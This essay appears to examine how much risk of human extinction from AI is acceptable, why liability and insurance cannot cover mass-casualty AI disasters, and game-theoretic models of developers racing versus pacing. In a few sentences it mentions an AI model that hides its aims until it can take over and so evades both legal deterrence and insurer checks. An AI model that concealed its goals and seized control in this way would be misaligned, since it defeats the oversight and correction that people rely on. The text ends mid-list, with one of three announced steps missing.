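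The American midterm elections of November 2026 did not meet that standard. Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans. Even a vote entirely about AI would have covered only about 4% of the world's population. Consent also has a weakness as a guide to policy, because people who die of diseases that AI might have cured did not consent to a delay either. Häggström takes the usual view that not imposing new dangers on people has priority over saving them from existing ones, but someone who thinks failing to save a life is as bad as taking one would disagree.

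Consent doesn't require zero risk. Häggström would not object to a taxi manoeuvre with a one-in-10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. He is less sure about one in a million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a great many for a single product. But he doesn't trust expected values enough to reject the risk on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything.

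The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save humanity from other dangers it faces. Häggström has not disclosed his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he estimates to be in double-digit percentages.

He also warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under one half (0.98³⁵). To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. No single developer can enforce that total, because it also depends on its rivals' releases.

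### Growth against extinction

Economists usually ask whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, as Charles Jones does in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the wealth gained.

If society runs AI for *T* years, expected welfare is e^(−δT) × u(c), where δ is the annual risk of extinction, u(c) is the welfare from living at consumption level c, and c grows at rate g. Running AI a little longer raises consumption but risks extinction. The gain exceeds the expected loss as long as g/δ is greater than the value of life measured in units of consumption. Jones starts that value at 6, meaning that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, society should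 stop running AI when the value reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare when γ is 1, but only half as much as the previous doubling when γ is 2. With the higher γ, rich people have less to gain from more consumption but could still lose their lives, so they become cautious sooner.

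| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times the start | 2% |

A fairly technical assumption therefore lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to about one in forty. Many economists consider a γ of 2 at least as plausible as 1. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would justify no more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because total welfare would rise only from 6 units to 7.

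The starting value of 6 also gives a test that does not depend on γ. Running AI is worth it at the outset only if it adds more than six times as much to annual growth as to the annual risk of extinction. At Hubinger's 1% a year, AI would have to raise growth by more than 6 percentage points, about three times the usual growth rate of a rich country. At Williams's 33%, it would have to raise growth by about 200 points, which nobody seriously expects.

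Jones found an exception when AI also cures diseases and extends life. Even cautious people might then accept a substantial risk of extinction, because these benefits and the danger are both measured in years of life, and extra years lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

### The people who would die during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom centres his argument on that exception. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If people have 40 years left on average but could expect 1,400 years after a success, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%.

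That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but developers usually choose between building it now and building it somewhat later. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom himself often favours moving quickly until a system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment, because a short pause at that stage could greatly improve safety.

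*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides numbers to test this, though they describe a scenario and are not estimates. Three developers racing each other get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%. On Bostrom's most optimistic assumption, the extra 51 months would result in about 260 million additional deaths, or 3.2% of humanity. Gan's definition of catastrophe includes losses of control that people might survive. But if even one in twenty catastrophes killed everyone, the slower path would still save lives overall.

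Bostrom's argument depends heavily on whose lives count. An 80-year-old American has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old about 0.1%. If both care only about their own survival and expect superintelligence to prevent their deaths, the older person should want a year's delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 5 percentage points. For the younger person, about 0.1 points is enough.

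Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Häggström cites one of Bostrom's earlier estimates, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk of extinction by only one in 160 million. Bostrom's two calculations support very different speeds of AI development because they include different people. Häggström sees much merit in longtermism, the view that future lives matter greatly, but he thinks there is no need to invoke it when the danger is to people alive today.

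The case for speed is weakest on the benefits it assumes. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would end ageing, or that its treatments would reach everyone soon. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths in its early years, a cut in extinction risk of less than 0.1 percentage points would justify a year's delay. Ordinary AI could also produce new medicines while developers held back their most dangerous systems, so fewer people would die because of the delay.

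### Does any of these standards justify the present risk?

Whether the present risk is acceptable depends on how large it is, which nobody knows. If it is a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, as Hubinger believes, it is unacceptable by the standard of consent, because people have not agreed to it and most Americans want to go more slowly. Jones's calculation makes it acceptable if γ is 1 and growth reaches 10% a year, but not if γ is 2, unless AI also extends lives considerably. By Bostrom's argument, a much higher risk could be acceptable if the only alternative were never to build superintelligence. If the risk is one in a million, most people would probably accept it for a cure for cancer, though Häggström would still want a democratic decision.

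There is more agreement that a developer should remove risk when doing so takes little money or time. A person who cares about consent has no reason to permit such risk. In Jones's calculation, it is pure loss because society would have the same growth without it. In Bostrom's, a short delay is worthwhile if it saves more people than die during it. Screening DNA orders and protecting models against jailbreaks are probably justified by all three standards, even if the risk of a pandemic is several times lower than the forecasters thought. A pause of several years is much harder to judge because its value depends on how much safer AI would be afterward.

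## Who pays for a catastrophe

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer that caused it, which economists call an externality. The usual legal remedy is liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay the victims. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does has a good reason to prevent it. Liability works tolerably well for defective products such as faulty ladders, but badly for mass loss of life, because no company has enough money to pay for that much harm.

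### What a developer could pay

Suppose a developer causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. Let *H* be the harm in dollars and *W* the developer's total wealth, which is the most its victims could collect. Then:

- society's expected cost = *p* × *H*
- the developer's expected cost = *p* × min(*H*, *W*)

Here min(*H*, *W*) means the smaller of the harm *H* and the developer's wealth *W*. When the harm is smaller than the developer's wealth, the two costs are equal and the developer's incentive is aligned. When the harm is larger, the developer bears only the fraction *W*/*H* of it.

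American regulators value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. The example below assumes the developer's wealth is $1.5 trillion, the low end of the estimates of Anthropic's stock-market value in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

| Deaths | Harm | Share the developer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.65 billion | 100% |
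| 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | 100% |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 11.5% |
| 10 million | $130 trillion | 1.2% |
| 8 billion | $104,000 trillion | 0.001% |

The share drops below 100% at about 115,000 deaths, and deaths beyond that point add nothing to what the developer pays. A safeguard that kept a pandemic's toll to one million instead of ten million would be worth $117 trillion to the world but nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt either way. The developer would gain something from a safeguard that made the pandemic less likely, but cutting the chance of a million deaths by one in a thousand is worth $13 billion to society and only $1.5 billion to the developer. Liability therefore gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. The last row of the table overstates the developer's share, since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

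Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe. Anthropic would reach that point well below 115,000 deaths, because most of its $1.5 trillion valuation is investors' estimate of future profits, and its share price would collapse after a disaster. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has about $131 billion on hand, which would cover damages for roughly 10,000 deaths. In a bankruptcy the victims would also have to compete with other creditors. The New Republic reports that Anthropic has committed to $475 billion of data-centre agreements over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel.

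*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers will cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups could not, and at the time it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could without raising more money. Anthropic now has enough money on hand. But $20 billion would cover the damages for only about 1,500 deaths, so a company that could pay for an industrial accident could still fall far short of the damages from a pandemic.

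Trout also doubts that the problem is mainly about money. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If he is right, making developers able to pay would not by itself make them careful.

### What the formula leaves out

Besides paying damages, a developer may lose customers after a disaster, and the government may restrict the whole industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. This shared risk gives Anthropic a reason to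 want its rivals to be careful, but it gives any one developer a weaker reason to be careful itself, because its rivals would bear part of the loss.

Ordinary market pressure does little to prevent mass death. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's customers from those that hurt other people. Customers can switch to a safer product, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce errors that annoy or injure them. Most victims of an AI-enabled pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer, so they could not put pressure on it by switching.

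Criminal law could in theory deter companies more than damages can, but only through the threat of prison. A fine comes out of the same limited wealth as damages, so it adds nothing once a company is bankrupt. To send an executive to prison, prosecutors would have to prove that that particular person was at fault. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers in 2010, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to $4 billion in criminal penalties, but nobody went to prison.

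Fear for their own lives also gives executives a reason to be cautious, but mostly about extinction. A pandemic that killed a million people at random would have a one in 8,000 chance of killing any given executive. Even when considering extinction, an executive may take only their own death into account and disregard those of the other eight billion people.

The formula also overstates liability because it leaves out the chance that a court would not hold the developer responsible. After a biological attack, victims would have to show that the model made a difference, which would be even harder if the attacker had used several companies' models.

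Payment can also come very late. The courts took until 2008 to settle the punitive damages for the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, and they cut the jury's $5 billion award to about a tenth. If a developer has a 30% chance of being held liable for a million deaths, would pay ten years later, and discounts future costs at 10% a year, its expected loss falls from 11.5% of the expected harm to about 1.3%.

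The people who made the decisions that led to a catastrophe may have left the company by the time it happens. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who points out that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before it happens and keeping any bonuses earned from faster growth. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't owe the company's debts.

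The formula also uses the true probability of a catastrophe, but a developer acts on its own estimate. People often treat very small chances as zero, and Trout cites evidence that managers share such biases. A founder who is sure the model is safe expects to pay nothing, however rich the company is. A developer that expects a government rescue also expects to pay less, because taxpayers would bear some of the loss. It is unclear how likely a rescue is, and an AI disaster might instead turn the government against the industry, as happened with nuclear power.

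### Strict liability and punitive damages

Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Trout writes that courts tend to compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If no developer runs a certain safety test, a court may find that skipping it was reasonable, so developers as a group have a reason to keep standards low.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was. This gives it a reason to consider whether to release a model at all, as well as how thoroughly to test it. Trout favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents and would make the developer the only party responsible, so that companies can't shift the blame to one another. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the rule wouldn't increase the money the developer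 has to pay them. Strict liability is therefore most useful for disasters that are large but that the developer can afford to pay for, such as one that kills a few hundred people.

A developer can't pay more in damages than it has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes to get around this limit with punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' actual losses, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. The developer would pay for the catastrophe it might have caused while it could still afford to.

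A simple way to set the award is to divide the expected harm the developer could not pay for by the chance of a near miss. Suppose the chance of a million-death catastrophe is one in 10,000, and the chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit is one in 100. If the catastrophe would do $13 trillion in harm and the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, it could not pay for the remaining $11.5 trillion. The award should then be $11.5 trillion × 0.0001 ÷ 0.01, or $115 billion, which the developer could perhaps pay. At the same odds, the method would work for catastrophes of up to roughly 12 million deaths. For extinction, the award would be over $1,000 trillion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

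American courts would be unlikely to award $115 billion on these grounds today. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's losses would be constitutional. If a break-in by AI agents cost the victim $10 million, the punitive award would probably have to stay below $100 million, less than a thousandth of the $115 billion. Legislators could change some of these rules, but a judge would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

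Weil's approach also depends on having near misses to punish. If a system behaved well until it could take over, courts would have no earlier case to rule on. And the prospect of a $115 billion award would greatly strengthen developers' existing incentive to hide near misses, so the law would need to punish concealment severely enough to outweigh that incentive.

### Whether insurers will cover AI

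A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe may not be able to insure against it either. Anthropic warned prospective investors of this in its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company said that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to. Anthropic also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to get cover for some liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

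Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion. If they spent all of it on one catastrophe with a million deaths, they would cover about 8% of the harm and have no surplus left for other disasters, such as hurricanes.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to protect investors, so the law covers threats to *W*, not the full size of *H*. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

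Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it, so the count doesn't show how many policies contain one. Some insurers sell policies written for AI, but some of these cover only a named model used for its stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. On a strict reading, that could exclude every large language model.

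The exclusions matter more for everyday losses than for catastrophes, which were mostly uninsured already. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. At $13 million per death, that would cover 23 deaths, fewer than half the number in California's definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic was already using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, as Semafor also reported.

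Insurers hesitate partly because they set prices from past losses, and EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data on AI incidents. Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon told a conference in April 2026 that cyber insurance prices are based on historical claims, Insurance Times reported. Even a good record of claims involving last year's AI models might predict losses from the next ones poorly.

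Insurers' retreat from AI may restrain the developers' customers more than the developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. A hospital might therefore decline to rely on an AI system, which would reduce the danger from the system's errors. But both a developer with $131 billion on hand and an attacker can operate without insurance.

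### Compulsory insurance

Few developers will buy insurance against damages they could never pay, so some scholars want the law to require it. The premium turns a possible future loss into an immediate expense, which even a short-sighted manager will notice. An insurer can also inspect the developer, charge less for better safeguards or refuse cover.

Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers found that an insurance requirement substantially improved small companies' environmental record. Most large companies were unaffected, presumably because they could already pay for the damage they caused. But insurance can also give a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure on the company to be careful outweighs this effect.

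Trout argues that the details of the insurance requirement determine which effect is stronger. He expects little from a law that makes many AI companies buy $100 million of general cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete on price. He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. He would bar them from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would provide no outside check. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit if demand grows, though he states that it did not fund the research.

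The largest developers could easily afford the premiums. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Finding insurers to sell that much cover would be harder. Trout expects the private market to fail somewhere above $500 million.

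But $2 billion would cover compensation for only about 150 deaths. Even $20 billion would add only 1.3% to the resources of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so for the largest developers the main benefit of insurance would be outside inspection. The insurer's loss is also capped, so it has a strong incentive to prevent any disaster that would use up the policy, but no financial reason to care whether that disaster kills 200 people or 200 million. Trout expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of related larger ones too. That seems likely for good security around a model's weights, but such measures seem less likely to reduce the risk from a model that hides its aims until it can take over.

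Whether insurers can judge the risk also matters. In 1981 researchers calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas an official study had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events as evidence that the insurers were closer. The worldwide record of about one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years lies between the two estimates, but the insurers at least erred on the side of caution. Insurers judged terrorism much less well. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

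Trout concludes that insurers handle known dangers fairly well but can be ruined by those they have not imagined. Developers have already named biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, so insurers at least know about these. But an insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both according to their size. Developers might then do less of their risky business, but being more careful would not lower their premiums.

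### Pools and state backing

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not cover them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, directed liability to them, limited total liability and had the government back losses that private insurance could not cover. Insurers responded by pooling their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs engineers to inspect plants and charges more to insure worse ones. In 1975 Congress added a second layer of coverage, under which all operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant.

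The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979 despite the inspections and the shared bill. After the accident, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which now uses the institute's findings in its pricing. Trout considers this one of the best examples of an industry regulating itself and hopes AI developers will form a mutual before their first disaster. AI developers would find cooperation harder because they compete for the same customers and guard the research they would have to share. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other.

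Copying the limit on liability could make matters worse, because a cap replaces *W* in the formula with a smaller number. If a law capped liability at $20 billion, a developer worth $1.5 trillion would gain only $20 million by cutting the chance of a million deaths by one in a thousand, compared with $1.5 billion without the cap. Trout answers that a high enough cap does little damage, because companies stop adding precautions once the possible loss is very large. That may be true of routine safeguards, but it is less convincing for a delay that costs a developer $1 billion in sales.

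A government could instead charge developers each year for the expected harm they couldn't pay for, *p* × (*H* − *W*). Trout has suggested a similar scheme, in which the state would sell cover for disasters that private insurers won't take on. This is the only one of these remedies that could in principle close the whole gap, but the government would have to choose a value for *p*. For a million deaths, the annual charge would be $1.15 billion if *p* were one in 10,000 a year and $115 billion if it were one in 100. The larger charge is well above Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The government would also have to lower the charge for developers that made their models safer. The flat per-barrel tax that finances the United States' oil-spill fund gives companies no reason to prevent spills, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate.

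## Why competing developers choose speed

Liability affects how much a developer would have to pay after a catastrophe, but competition also discourages caution, because a developer that slows down may lose its market to a rival. Even a company that could pay for every death it caused might therefore take too much risk. Researchers often describe the choice as between racing, which means developing as fast as possible, and pacing, which means limiting the growth of capabilities to what safety work can keep up with.

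### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each must either race or go slowly. The numbers here are invented. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does and 4% if neither does. Developers moving at the same speed each win half the time, while a lone racer wins 90% of the time. If a catastrophe happens, neither developer gets the prize and each loses a further amount, *L*.

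If both developers race, the prize survives 80% of the time and each wins it half of those times. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 in winnings, minus an average loss of 0.2*L*. The same calculation applies to the other cases.

| What the developer and its rival do | Developer's expected payoff | Payoff if *L* is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40 − 0.2*L* | −20 |
| Both pace | 48 − 0.04*L* | 36 |
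| It races, its rival paces | 79.2 − 0.12*L* | 43.2 |
| It paces, its rival races | 8.8 − 0.12*L* | −27.2 |

Switching from pacing to racing raises a developer's expected winnings from 48 to 79.2 if the rival paces, and from 8.8 to 40 if the rival races. In both cases the developer gains 31.2, but the danger rises by 8 percentage points, which adds 0.08*L* to the developer's expected loss. Racing is therefore the better choice for the developer whenever *L* is below 390, whatever the rival does.

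Yet both developers would do better if both paced, at every value of *L*. Racing only helps one developer take the prize from the other, and it makes it less likely that anyone gets it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Once *L* passes 200, each developer expects a net loss from racing but still races because pacing alone would be worse. Quitting wouldn't help either, because with *L* at 300, a developer that quit would have no chance of the prize and, if the risk stayed at 12%, would expect to lose 36.

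Above 390, both developers would pace without any agreement, but each would have to weigh a catastrophe almost four times as heavily as the prize. Financial losses alone are unlikely to carry that much weight, because a company can't lose more than it has. Its leaders would also have to care a good deal about their own lives or other people's.

The result also depends heavily on how much speed improves a developer's chance of winning. If a lone racer won 60% of the time instead of 90%, a developer would gain only 4.8 by switching to racing, and both would pace once *L* passed 60. Reducing the advantage of speed could therefore slow the race as effectively as making developers more afraid.

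### More rivals and more hostile ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), an early and often-cited paper, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. Teams also have a level of enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

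If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is the highest possible skill. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why hostility could matter as much as the number of competitors.

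*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises existential risk. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, as the two developers do when *L* is between 200 and 390.

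They also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at that critical number of firms. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because those firms can spend more on both safety and capability. Limiting everyone's access to computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with few firms.

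In both models, risk is generally lower with fewer developers, whereas competition policy usually aims for more. In Gan's illustrative calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But in one version of Gan's model, adding rivals can make each developer slow down, so the total risk rises only because more of them are doing dangerous work.

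### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that companies might not slow down even if the possible disaster were very severe. In his model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. A player that waits can still suffer that loss if its rival deploys an unsafe system, so the size of the loss does not affect the comparison between going first and going second.

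For example, suppose a system has a 90% chance of being safe, deploying it reduces a player's payoff by 10, and a disaster would reduce every player's payoff by 1,000. Deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds about 122, but each player would rather go first than second once the prize exceeds about 11. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the top of that range would rise to about 1,120 and the bottom would stay at about 11.

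Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds back from a first strike normally survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In the AI race he describes, a developer that holds back gets no such protection.

Tan's result depends on the assumptions that somebody will deploy and that the danger is the same whoever does. In the two-developer game above, however, each developer that paces lowers the risk by 8 points, so a large enough *L* stops the race. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a developer that holds back makes a catastrophe less likely or just leaves somebody else to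 cause it.

Tan also considers a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 85%, and counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 units, going first is worth an extra 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. He calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers most afraid of catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Two rivals can each sincerely believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong.

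He proposes liability and sharing the prize as remedies. The liability would have to equal twice one player's loss from the disaster, which a developer could not pay after mass death. Sharing the prize avoids that problem, because the winner would pay out of its gains. If the loser received nearly half, there would be little to gain from going first. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share when it was richer and more powerful than anyone trying to enforce it.

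### When pacing can last

In the two-developer game, each side chooses once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which gives pacing a better chance. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

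What happens depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, only racing is stable. Each firm would earn more by racing forever than by pacing, whatever its rival did.
- If the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. Firms pace if each expects the other to, and race if each expects the other to race.
- If the danger is high, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

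The boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival improves. In one example, *g* is one half, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the danger is 0.9, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Two evenly matched firms then get 0.40 each from pacing and about 0.34 from racing, so both prefer to pace. But suppose a firm with a small lead faces a rival committed to racing. If it slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing at once, so it races.

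Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to keep pacing development, because they give up less speed by doing so. Waiting to cooperate can make pacing harder, because once capabilities are far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader would lose so much from a long pause that it prefers to keep racing.

In this model, danger means only danger to the firms' own profits. Developers may therefore race because they think their companies are safe, even when the public is not. The model also implies that better evidence of danger could persuade them to pace, which is more hopeful than Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face fits Fudenberg and Koh's model somewhat better, since several chief executives came out in favour of pacing within weeks, though they gave up little by saying so.

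### One developer's restraint and a common rule

If one developer commits to slowing down, its rivals may slow down too, because they have less to fear from being second. UChicago News reports that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that a convincing commitment can leave every firm better off. It has to be convincing because a rival that expects the developer to speed up again has no reason to slow down.

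Gan calculates what such restraint might achieve when three developers each spend half their computing power on capability research. If one cuts that share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from one third to about 1%, a loss that few boards would accept.

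| Scenario with three developers | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, in addition to limiting speed, would lower the risk from 6% to 4.1%. Without a limit on speed, the same requirement would lower the risk only to 53.6%, because the developers would respond by racing faster.

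Gan also estimates why developers race. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Of the 0.083, impatience for profit accounts for 0.0025 and disregard for the danger to rivals for 0.005. The remaining 0.075 comes from the better odds of winning the prize.

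This result depends on the strength of the prize, which Gan chose so that the developers in the model would spend half their computing power on research. The calculation shows how strong the prize must be to explain that behaviour, but doesn't show that real developers behave this way. The prize and the disregard for rivals also reinforce each other, so the prize's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two Gan removes from the model first. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%.

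Open publication would also remove the advantage of being first. If every developer published its capability research immediately, in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish too. The model also covers only loss of control, not misuse, which open publication could make easier.

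### What nobody has measured

None of these researchers measured how large the prize is, how much risk developers believe they are taking, or how real rivals react when a competitor slows down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can change the outcome. That argument is more plausible for errors that hurt a developer's customers than for a pandemic that would mostly kill other people.

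*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simplified race drove human participants towards unsafe development. If that also holds for companies, developers trying to catch up may pose a greater danger than the leader. But people in an experiment have far less at stake than a company's directors.

The race models' weakest assumption is probably that the winner takes everything, or nearly everything. Several developers now each earn billions of dollars, and the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months. On that evidence, coming second is quite profitable. It could become much less profitable if AI automates its own research and turns a lead of a few months into a permanent one. The race models may therefore be a better description of what developers fear than of today's market.

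### The calls to slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh report that a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier*, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. If the models are right, it also addresses the right problem, because the result could bind the employees' own companies and their rivals alike.

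Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and he proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each developer.
2. Developers coordinate the pace of progress across the industry.
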